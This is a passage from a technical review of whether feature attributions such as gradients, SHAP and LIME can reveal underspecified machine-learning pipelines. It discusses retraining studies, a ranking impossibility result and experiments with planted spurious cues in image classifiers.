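Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that this amount can be any function $q(x)$ of the input. Adding $q(x)$ to all the logits adds $\nabla q(x)$ to each logit's gradient, but the probabilities stay the same on every input, realistic or not.

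An X-ray classifier with the logits $x_1$ for "sick" and $-x_1$ for "healthy" uses only the lung shadow, $x_1$, and the gradient of its "sick" logit is $(1, 0)$. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient to $(1, 10)$. The scanner mark, $x_2$, then looks ten times as important as the shadow, although the classifier still ignores it. Conversely, a classifier with the logits $x_1 + x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$ uses both features equally. Subtracting $x_2$ from both logits changes the gradient of the "sick" logit to $(1, 0)$, so the gradient no longer shows that the classifier uses the scanner mark.

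This is consistent with the good result for gradients, because the gradient is correct about the logit. But if the decision depends on differences between logits, a single logit is the wrong quantity to explain. Taking the gradient of the difference cancels $q$ and removes the problem. Many saliency methods nevertheless use a single logit, including, according to Srinivas and Fleuret, the original gradient maps and Grad-CAM.

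This change does not affect gradients of the loss, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that these gradients can be unstable in another way. Adding a fast, shallow ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ and its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10. A limit on how fast gradients change, like the one in the positive result of Günther and colleagues, would exclude such ripples.

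Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, real ones often trace the outline of the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like, and the gradients reflect this model. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks to make the implicit image model better or worse. Cleaner gradient maps did not indicate a more accurate classifier. The network with the worse image model had the noisiest maps but reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for one with a better image model and much cleaner maps.

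They also used the maps to choose the least relevant pixels of an image, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how well an ordinary network still classified the result. Maps from the networks with better image models worked better for this than the ordinary network's own maps. A network's own map can therefore be a worse guide to how it classifies than another network's map, which complicates comparing saliency maps across seeds. Two maps may differ because the networks' implicit image models differ, even if the networks classify images the same way.

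### Why a stable ranking can be a bad sign

The results so far concern whether a score describes its own model, while Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, take each model's scores as given and ask what a single ranking of features can convey about a whole pipeline. They want the ranking to be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. They prove, in a proof checked by computer in Lean, that no ranking can be all three when retraining can reverse the order of two correlated features.

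Suppose a lender's pipeline can return one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models. To avoid this, the ranking must either change from model to model or report a tie.

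Instability in explanations across models is the signal to look for when detecting underspecification, although users often want stable explanations and Caraker and colleagues treat instability as a defect to fix by averaging over models. If two models rely on different features, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, so a method that gives the same answer for every seed may be missing the difference. In the two-feature example, conditional SHAP gives the same attributions for $f$ and $g$ because it never evaluates them on the inputs where they disagree.

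## Studies that retrain a model and compare the explanations

The proofs rule out a guarantee that attributions will expose every difference between models, but attributions could still expose most of the differences that arise in practice. Several research groups have studied this by training many models on the same data, explaining each one and measuring how much the explanations vary. All of them found variation, often a lot of it. Whether the variation shows that a pipeline is underspecified depends on its cause, and most of the experiments can't separate the possible causes.

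### Using the spread of explanations as a detector

Hinns, Fan and colleagues (2021) make the most direct proposal in *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification using Feature Attribution Explainable AI*. They train many models of similar accuracy, explain them all with SHAP, and treat widely differing explanations as a sign that the pipeline is underspecified.

They introduce the idea with strings of five bits. In their first dataset, the positive strings are 01101, 11101, 11111 and 01111, and the negative ones are 00000, 00010, 10010 and 10000. Three one-bit rules fit these data. A string could be positive because its second bit is 1, because its third is, or because its fifth is. Nothing favours one rule over another, since the three bits are equal in every string. A second dataset adds four more strings. The new positive string 01001 has a 0 in third place and the new positive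 string 11100 has a 0 in fifth place, so only the rule about the second bit survives. (The new negative strings, 00001 and 10111, rule out the same two rules.)

As with the X-ray models, a pipeline does not necessarily return every rule that fits. A linear model trained from zero weights would always split its weight equally among the three identical bits, so its explanations would agree across runs even on the first dataset. On the second dataset, more than one rule still fits if the pipeline can combine bits. The rule "the second bit is 1, and so is the third or the fifth" also fits all twelve strings, but it classifies 01000 as negative, while the one-bit rule classifies it as positive.

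To measure the spread among real models, Hinns and colleagues add up each feature's SHAP scores over the whole dataset and rank the features by their totals. They compare two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For $K$ models, they average this over all pairs of models:

$$T = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tau_{ij}.$$

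A value of 1 means that every model ranks the features identically. Suppose two lending models rank income first, debt second and age third, and a third model swaps income and debt. The first two models have $\tau = 1$. Each agrees with the third on the order of two of the three feature pairs, which gives $\tau = \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$. The average over the three pairs of models is therefore $T = (1 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13)/3 \approx 0.56$.

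The study's published formula adds up each feature's signed scores, so a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others can have a total near zero. For a linear model explained against the average of the same dataset, every total is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on the feature. SHAP users normally avoid this by taking absolute values before adding. Unless the study's software did so too, some of its rankings may have had little to do with importance.

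The experiments used random forests, which are collections of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Hinns and colleagues took four public datasets, on strings, house prices, the age of abalone and edible mushrooms, and cut each one down to a range of sizes. They trained 100 forests at each size and repeated the whole procedure ten times. As the datasets grew, both $T$ and accuracy rose and then levelled off.

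They then applied the method to 3,937 daily records from 12 parts of the UK during the first year of COVID-19. The forests used case numbers and control measures, such as closed schools or pubs, to predict whether the epidemic was growing that day. The researchers drew 11 random samples of 100 to 3,500 records, trained 100 forests on each, and measured accuracy on the remaining records. Again, $T$ and accuracy rose together.

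One would expect this pattern even if $T$ measured only a shortage of data, because models trained on 100 records are worse than models trained on 3,500 and differ more from each other. Comparing two pipelines with the same accuracy and different values of $T$ would be more informative, but the study doesn't do this.

Hinns and colleagues also did not test their models on out-of-distribution data. The four public datasets supplied both the training and the test records, and the accuracy figures for them include the training records. The COVID-19 test records came from the same months and regions as the training records, so many were probably a day away from a training record. The researchers could have run a harder test on the same data by training the forests on the spring and summer of 2020 and checking whether those with different explanations gave different predictions for the winter.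 They call the spread a good indicator of underspecification, but they did not observe any model fail.

Hinns and colleagues' argument depends on the assumption that two models have the same inductive bias, meaning the same tendency to generalise in one way and not another, if they give the same explanation for a prediction. The table in the previous section contains a counterexample. The model that needs both features and the model that needs either one have the same SHAP scores for every patient in the data, but they disagree about new patients. Reducing the scores to a ranking loses more information. In the X-ray case, the weights $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.99, 0.01)$ both rank the lung shadow above the scanner mark, so $\tau = 1$. At a hospital where every image carries the mark, the second model gives a healthy patient a clearly negative score of $-0.98$. The first gives $-0.02$, so a little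 noise would make the score positive and the patient would be wrongly diagnosed.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

Training a neural network involves more randomness than training a random forest. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) retrained networks while changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). It used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (fluid in the lungs).

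To measure consistency, they train a logistic regression for each pair of retrained models to tell from an explanation alone which of the two models it belongs to. If the regression is right a fraction $M$ of the time, the separability of the pair is $2|M - 0.5|$, and consistency is 1 minus the average separability. If the regressions can only guess, consistency is 1. For convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different seeds, $M$ was about 0.975, which gives a consistency of 0.05.

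| Model | Data | Accuracy | Consistency of SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | 98.3% | 0.03 |
| ResNet18, a deeper network | Digits | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | Chest X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |

Integrated Gradients gave lower figures still, 0.17 for the DenseNet and 0 for a convolutional network on the digits.

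These numbers measure how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. If one model's score for a single corner pixel were always slightly higher than the other's, a logistic regression could tell every time which model an explanation came from. Consistency would then be 0 even if nobody could tell the heat maps apart by eye. One advantage over a plain distance is that the regression can't use random noise to tell the models apart if the noise has the same distribution in both sets of explanations.

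Retraining barely changes a support vector machine, as with Ribeiro's newsgroup classifier. The score of 0.94 that Watson and colleagues treat as evidence of robustness is therefore more useful as a check that the measure stays high when the models stay the same. It doesn't show that the model uses the right evidence.

On the chest X-rays, the scores differed between runs both in the lungs and heart and in the background. Watson and colleagues suggest that each network had learned different spurious correlations from the background. They may be right, but the comparison didn't include images with altered backgrounds, so it can't show that either network's output depended on the background.

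In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured something closer to what a rejected loan applicant would see. They used three datasets, on missed credit-card payments, serious loan delinquency and car-insurance claims. For each, they tried 408 model configurations with three seeds apiece, then trained the best configuration 100 times with new seeds. Those 100 models differ only in their seeds, so they show underspecification in the strict sense. For comparison, the researchers kept the 36 best models from the original search, which also differ in their settings and sometimes in their design.

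For each of 1,000 held-out people, a model's explanation consists of the three features with the largest Shapley values and their signs. Two models' explanations for the same person disagree if the features differ or if a shared feature has a different sign. They contradict each other if any top feature raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other. The table gives the probabilities of disagreement and contradiction for a random pair of models.

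| | Credit card | Loan delinquency | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, seed only | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Disagreement, best models overall | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Contradiction, seed only | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Contradiction, best models overall | 36.5% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

Changing the seed altered the top three features between a third and half of the time but almost never reversed the direction of a feature's effect. The test for disagreement is strict, because the whole explanation counts as different even if a tiny change swaps third and fourth features with nearly equal scores.

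Brunet and colleagues used the same random samples for every model, so two models that computed the same function would have received identical explanations. The differences in the table therefore reflect real differences between functions, at least on the spliced inputs that the method evaluates. The size of these differences also depends on the explainer's settings. For the figures in the table, the researchers filled in missing features from 100 training examples. When they used a single average applicant instead, disagreement among the same models, which differed only in random seed, rose to 72.1%, 54.1% and 48.1%.

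Comparing predictions would often have missed these differences. In the credit-card and insurance data, how much a person's predicted risk varied across models was barely correlated with how well the models' explanations for that person agreed (between $-0.17$ and $0.23$, depending on the set-up). In the loan data, people whose predictions varied more tended to have explanations that agreed less, but the correlation was only moderate (between $-0.34$ and $-0.58$).

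Parajuli and Racharak (2025), in *A Framework for Identifying Underspecification in Image Classification Pipeline Using Post-Hoc Analyzer*, tested which part of an image pipeline causes the most spread in explanations. They varied the network design, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and the initial weights, one at a time, on handwritten digits, a ten-class set of photographs called Imagenette, and pictures of cats and dogs. Test accuracy stayed between 97% and 99.5% when they varied the design or the optimiser, and the ten sets of initial weights tried on each dataset gave similar results. For each image that every model classified correctly, they reduced each explanation to a mask. LIME's mask contained the two or three most important patches, and SHAP's contained every pixel that scored above a fifth of the maximum. They then averaged the cosine distance between masks, which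 is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks with no overlap. For example, two LIME masks that each contain three equal-sized patches and share two of them have a distance of 1/3.

The network design caused the most spread on all three datasets, with both LIME and SHAP, and Parajuli and Racharak conclude that it is the main factor in underspecification. But a developer normally chooses the design deliberately and keeps it, so retraining would produce only the smaller spread from seeds. For the photographs, that spread may be an underestimate, because the networks started from weights already trained on a larger collection and a new seed presumably changed only the layers on top. On the other hand, Parajuli and Racharak noticed that LIME's own randomness made its explanations slightly inconsistent. They don't report how much two explanations of the same network would differ, so it's unclear how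 much of the seeds' effect on the LIME masks came from the networks.

### Models of different kinds

The largest comparison covers different classes of model as well as different seeds. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, with three seeds each. Wherever all five models gave a test case the same label, the study compared their SHAP scores in pairs, for a total of 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of these, the Spearman correlation between the two feature rankings was below 0.5, which the study counted as substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression.

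A smaller experiment on 20 datasets held the split between training and test data fixed. XGBoost, a tree-based method, disagreed substantially with logistic regression in 61.9% of comparisons. Two XGBoost models with different seeds never disagreed substantially, and their average correlation was 1.000 (standard deviation 0.000). Thackshanaramana takes this to mean that randomness in training contributes nothing to the disagreement and that the class of model explains all of it.

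A perfect correlation across 20 datasets is suspicious. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, points out that boosted trees such as XGBoost are deterministic unless training draws random subsets of the rows or columns. XGBoost doesn't do this by default, and Thackshanaramana's main study used the default settings. If the reruns did too, changing the seed had no effect and the experiment compared each model with a copy of itself. It would then provide no evidence about pipelines in which the seed matters, such as neural networks. In Thackshanaramana's study, pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially 34.4% of the time, not far below the 40.1% for tree-based against linear models in the same comparison. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result doesn't fit the account neatly.

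The gap between trees and logistic regression is harder to interpret because the study computed exact scores for the trees with TreeSHAP but estimated scores for the logistic regression with KernelSHAP. In its usual default form, TreeSHAP fills in missing features using the training examples that passed down each branch, whereas KernelSHAP takes values from a background sample. When features are correlated, the two methods can give different scores for the same function. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The mixture of SHAP methods could account for part of that drop, but Thackshanaramana attributes it to LIME fitting a linear model to everything and so making different model classes look alike, which could also contribute.

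Some of the gap must be real, though, because the models are different functions. Thackshanaramana calls them prediction-equivalent, but they agreed only on labels, and only on the 68.3% of test cases that the study selected because the labels matched. Logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% against 82.7% for XGBoost.

Two models can agree on some cases and still generalise differently. Suppose one predicts a high income when education times experience exceeds 0.25, and another when education plus experience exceeds 1, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. They agree about a person with 0.9 on both features and about a person with 0.1 on both. For someone with an education of 1 and experience of 0.1, only the second model predicts a high income. A tree can learn something close to the product, while a logistic regression on the two raw features can't. According to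 Thackshanaramana's theorem, the gap in explanations comes from interactions of this kind. The study's "explanation lottery" is then partly a correct detection of models that generalise differently. This detection is less impressive than it sounds, because comparing the predictions on the other 31.7% of test cases would also have shown a difference.

The same difficulty affects a comparison of automated machine-learning tools, which try many models and return the best. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) ran two of these tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets and checked whether the same features were important in the near-best models. They were concerned about "x-hacking", where an analyst picks whichever accurate model has the most convenient explanation. To score disagreement, they found the feature that ranked among the top few in the most near-best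 models, and subtracted that share of models from 1. If that feature is in the top few for only 40% of models, the score is 0.6.

AutoGluon's scores were mostly close to zero at small tolerances, and H2O's were higher and more variable. H2O's models also disagreed more in their predictions, so the explanations weren't the only sign of a problem. Woźnica and colleagues advise caution in comparing the tools because they capped H2O at 20 models when it ran out of memory, and because the tools computed importance differently. For AutoGluon, they measured how much worse each model performed after shuffling a feature's values, while for H2O's neural networks they used the size of the weights. A score of zero requires the models to agree on only one feature, so they may still differ on all the others.

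### Where the disagreement could come from

Noise in the explainer is the easiest source of variation to check. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a protocol with two seeds, one for training the model and one for choosing the background examples that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. An analyst first varies the training seed with the explainer fixed, then varies the explainer seed with one trained model fixed. If the explanations vary nearly as much in the second step as in the first, differences between the explanations of retrained models are weak evidence about the models themselves.

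In the studies that checked, noise in the explainer was not the main source of variation between explanations. When Thackshanaramana explained the same input ten times, TreeSHAP's scores did not vary and KernelSHAP's had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. But an explainer can also mislead in a way that repeated runs won't reveal. Bensmail trained neural networks with different seeds to distinguish tumours from normal tissue and found that a minority had SHAP scores in the opposite direction from the rest. Those scores explained a single logit, which raises the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret found with gradients, so some of the reversals may not reflect real differences between the networks.

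Correlated features are a harder case, because the difference they cause is real but may not matter. Brunet and colleagues work out how far a weight in a linear model can move while the error stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best. For two standardised features with correlation $r$, and with no penalty on large weights, moving the weights by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ from their best values adds

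$$\delta_1^2 + 2r\,\delta_1\delta_2 + \delta_2^2$$

to the mean squared error. The largest $\delta_1$ that keeps this below $\epsilon$ is

$$|\delta_1| = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1 - r^2}}.$$

With uncorrelated features, the weight can move by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. At $r = 0.9$ it can move 2.3 times as far, and at $r = 0.99$ about seven times as far, because the other weight compensates by moving in the opposite direction. If the range includes zero, two almost equally accurate models can give the feature's weight opposite signs. These ranges describe the whole Rashomon set, the set of almost equally accurate models, but a particular pipeline may produce models from only a small part of it.

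In Bensmail's main experiment, the pipeline does move through such a set, without any random seed. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to activity levels of 1,000 genes, combining 100 ways of dividing the patients into training and test groups with 100 strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. Each combination has only one best solution, and SHAP scores for these models involve no sampling. Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but their lists of the 50 most important genes shared only about 34 on average. In the LIME results, the gene HMGCS2 was on the strongly regularised list in 73 of the 100 divisions and on the weakly regularised list in none. For another gene, CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

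A strong penalty tends to spread weight across correlated genes, while a weak one allows most of it to fall on a few, so such lists could differ while describing much the same biology. Bensmail tested whether the two lists pointed to different biological pathways and found no consistent difference. However, the test was not very sensitive and missed a group of eight related genes that Bensmail had planted to check it.

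Whether two correlated features are interchangeable depends on where the model will be used. In Thackshanaramana's census models, XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mostly on years of education, sex and age. The relationship field has values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of many people, so the two models may be using much of the same information. That would hardly matter as long as the fields stayed correlated. But if a new form replaced both values with "spouse", XGBoost would lose that information, while logistic regression would still get it from the sex field. The lung shadow and the scanner mark are also correlated, and substituting one for the other is what makes the pipeline dangerous. Attributions can show that credit has moved from one feature to another, but someone who knows the data has to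 judge whether the correlation will last.

The remaining possibility is that the models respond to different evidence, which is what a search for underspecification is meant to find. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) checked for this directly in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict the quality of red wine. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best for that task, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. Then they compared pairs of models whose explanations ranked different features first. If model A's top feature is income and model B's is location, A should respond more than B to a change in income, and B more than A to a change in location.

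With SHAP, pairs failed this check 76% of the time on house prices and 66% on wine. A pair passes only if both comparisons come out right, so about 75% would fail by chance if the explanations contained no information about which model was more sensitive to what. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations within a Rashomon set often come from the explainer rather than the models.

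That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. Only 10–12% of SHAP comparisons involved different top features, and the researchers used 50 test inputs per dataset. They measured sensitivity by adding a fixed amount to one feature. SHAP instead compares a feature's actual value with typical ones, so a correct SHAP score can fail the check. The house-price models were also all boosted trees, whose output changes in steps, so a small shift in a feature may not change the prediction.

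The scores did contain some information about each individual model. The SHAP ranking of features had an average correlation with the model's measured sensitivities of 0.63 on house prices and 0.29 on wine. Scores can be good enough to describe one model roughly but too imprecise to separate two similar ones. LIME hardly separated the models. On wine, it ranked the same feature first for nearly every model on nearly every input. Spieker and colleagues could not determine whether that feature dominates all 27 models or whether LIME gives false reassurance by smoothing away their differences, because no one knew in advance what evidence the models used.

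## Experiments on models whose evidence is known

Researchers can plant evidence in the training data so that they know what a model uses before they look at its explanations. They add an artificial cue to the training images of one class, train some models on the altered images and others on the originals, and check from the models' behaviour which ones rely on the cue. If attributions can show that two models use different evidence, they should do so here, where the difference is large.

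These experiments test whether explanations differ when models rely on different evidence and agree when models rely on the same evidence. They don't test a full search for underspecification, because the models that use a given cue and the models that ignore it usually come from different training sets. An underspecified pipeline would produce both kinds of model from the same data.

### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

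The behavioural check matters because a model may ignore a planted cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes five cues planted in sound recordings, but the classifiers learned only four of them. A model can also rely on a cue to varying degrees. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers pasted a coloured square into the corner of some training photographs of dogs, and then into test photographs of ships. The more dog photographs had the square in training, the more often the network mistook a ship with the square for a dog. It also got worse at recognising dogs without the square.

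*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) made this check quantitative. The networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or distinguished ten dog breeds. The experiments used three cues, each paired with one class: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children just before puberty.

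If $j$ is the class that goes with the cue and $c(x)$ is the image $x$ with the cue added, a model's spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}(f) = P\big[f(c(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big].$$

Suppose a model puts 100 hands in groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 90 of them into the pre-puberty group, the model's score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

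A model with a score of 0.4 belongs to neither group, so the study compares only the extremes. Retraining an underspecified pipeline might well produce models in between, and those would presumably be harder to tell apart. The score also counts only changes in the predicted class, so a normal model's output may still shift a little when the tag appears, as long as the shift rarely changes the class.

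### Maps of a tag and maps of a blur

For each condition, Adebayo and colleagues trained five models with different seeds. They computed saliency maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradient values as it works back through the layers. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

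Their three main measures apply this index to different pairs of maps. One takes a spurious model's map of an image containing the cue and compares it with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good, because it means that the map reveals the reliance. Another compares a spurious and a normal model's maps of the same clean image. Here a high value is bad, because someone who looks only at clean images would see nothing wrong. The last compares the two models' maps of an image that contains the cue, and a high value means that the cue may look important even in a model that ignores it. A variant of this false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. The results for the hand X-rays were:

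| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tag:** spurious model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| **Tag:** normal model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| **Tag:** both models, tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| **Tag:** both models, clean image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| **Blur:** spurious model and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
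| **Blur:** both models, blurred image | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| **Blur:** both models, clean image | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

When a model relied on the tag, its maps marked the tag, and results for the stripes were similar. But the maps of normal models also marked the tag, only somewhat less. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, even that gap disappeared, and normal models' maps resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than spurious models' maps did (0.71). A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Some of these apparent false alarms may be accurate, since a tag can affect a normal model's output without changing the label, but a user who sees only the map can't tell whether the response is harmless or dangerous.

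The maps did much worse on blur. Across the three tasks, the similarity between spurious models' maps and the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35. A saliency map shows where the evidence is, and a blurred background covers the same pixels as a sharp one, so even a perfect map of the background would not say that blur was what mattered. (The blur figures may be less secure than they look. Another table in the same paper gives the blur models similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 to a map labelled "GT", which contradicts the figures above if GT means the ideal map.)

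Adebayo and colleagues point out that finding a visible tag also requires the user to explain an image that contains the tag and to ask about the class that goes with it. A clean image has no tag to mark. A gradient map could still highlight the empty corner where a tag would go, since adding something there would change the output. Integrated Gradients can't do this when the corner is black, because the study used a black baseline.

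Other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, needs the user to supply example images of the concept. With examples supplied by Adebayo and colleagues, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms. Its scores for ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign that anything was wrong. An extension of TCAV looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

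However, a cue that nobody suspects may still be present in the held-out data, which usually contain the same cues as the training data. In the X-ray case, every sick patient in the held-out set has the scanner mark. Adebayo and colleagues' test on clean images is therefore harder than the situation many developers face. The audio study's results are somewhat encouraging. Its software looked for concepts that recurred across many explanations, and it clearly described three of the four cues that the classifiers had learned. The fourth was wind, which it described only as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts for classifiers that had learned none. Four cues are too few to estimate a success rate, but examining explanations of many inputs together is probably a better way to find an unsuspected cue than examining them one at a time.

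### How similar are the maps of two normal models?

Adebayo and colleagues found that, for three of the four methods, the similarity between normal and spurious models' maps of clean hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39. By the paper's rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak visual similarity, so the maps looked quite different. Yet the researchers conclude that the maps of clean images don't reveal a spurious model.

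Whether that difference is useful depends on how similar the maps of two normal models with different seeds typically are. A similarity of 0.37 would be a clear warning if theirs were typically 0.9, but not if theirs were also 0.37, because the spurious model's map would then differ no more than another normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues had five models per condition and could have calculated this typical similarity, but their results don't include it.

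Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, made this comparison for chest X-rays. They trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the two sets of maps using the same index. For networks that detect a collapsed lung, six of the eight saliency methods had an average similarity below 0.5. SmoothGrad had the lowest, at 0.18, and its average was only 0.27 for networks that detect pneumonia. These figures aren't directly comparable with Adebayo and colleagues', because the images and networks were different, but they show that two ordinary networks can have maps at least as dissimilar as those of a normal and a spurious model.

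Choosing a more stable method does not necessarily help. The most repeatable method in Arun and colleagues' study was XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image and had similarities of 0.64 and 0.84. But when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays usually resemble each other. XRAI is therefore stable partly because it is insensitive to the model, which would also hide real differences between models.

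Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found a similar trade-off within SmoothGrad. Adding more noise to the copies of the image made the maps of separately trained networks more alike, but moved them further from the original gradients. They proved an upper limit on this distance that grows in proportion to the noise. They suggest staying close to the original gradients when debugging a model, and accepting more smoothing when studying patterns in the data. Searching for differences between models is closer to debugging, so their advice favors less smoothing for it.

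Arun and colleagues' comparison can't serve as a baseline on its own, because they didn't check what evidence their networks used. They mention that a chest tube indicates a collapsed lung. If one network relied on tubes and the other on the lung, part of the difference between their maps reflected a real difference in evidence. A proper baseline needs several models that have all passed the same behavioural check.

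### Training a classifier to read the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) built such a baseline into *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, their reply to Adebayo and colleagues. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different initial weights. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious model. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy on explanations of new images by the remaining 30 models of each kind.

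An EDS of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier would score about 0.5 if the maps of spurious models differed from those of normal models only as much as maps differ between seeds. Watson and colleagues had also trained classifiers to identify which model an explanation came from, but only for one pair of models at a time, so any quirk of either model was enough to tell the two apart. Cardozo and colleagues tested the classifier on models it had never seen, so it had to rely on features that spurious models have in common.

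The score also has a basis in information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal models. If the distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and the loss is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If they don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the loss is 0. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for this to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

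They first tried the score on artificial heat maps whose quality they controlled. The ideal maps marked a planted stripe for spurious models and the object for normal ones, while the random maps were pure noise. The classifier's accuracy was 82% on the ideal maps and 51% on the random ones. The SSIM measures did not separate ideal maps from random ones. On clean images, the similarity between spurious and normal models' maps was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random maps.

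The formula for SSIM suggests why. For two small windows $a$ and $b$ of the maps, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the index is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Where both maps are blank, only the constants remain and the index is exactly 1. Two maps that mark different small objects on a blank background therefore get a high average. Two maps of random noise also get a high average if the noise is faint compared with the constants, but Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.00023 between two images of random noise. A value such as 0.37 can be interpreted only against a baseline from the same kind of map.

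For the main experiment, Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in a simple room). The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on Integrated Gradients maps. "Clean images of other classes" are images without the cue, from any class except the one paired with it in training.

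| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean images of other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The cue therefore affected the maps more than the choice of seed did, even when the cue was as diffuse as noise. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see this effect. On the clean 3dshapes images, for example, the maps showed no obvious sign of a problem, although the classifier was almost always right.

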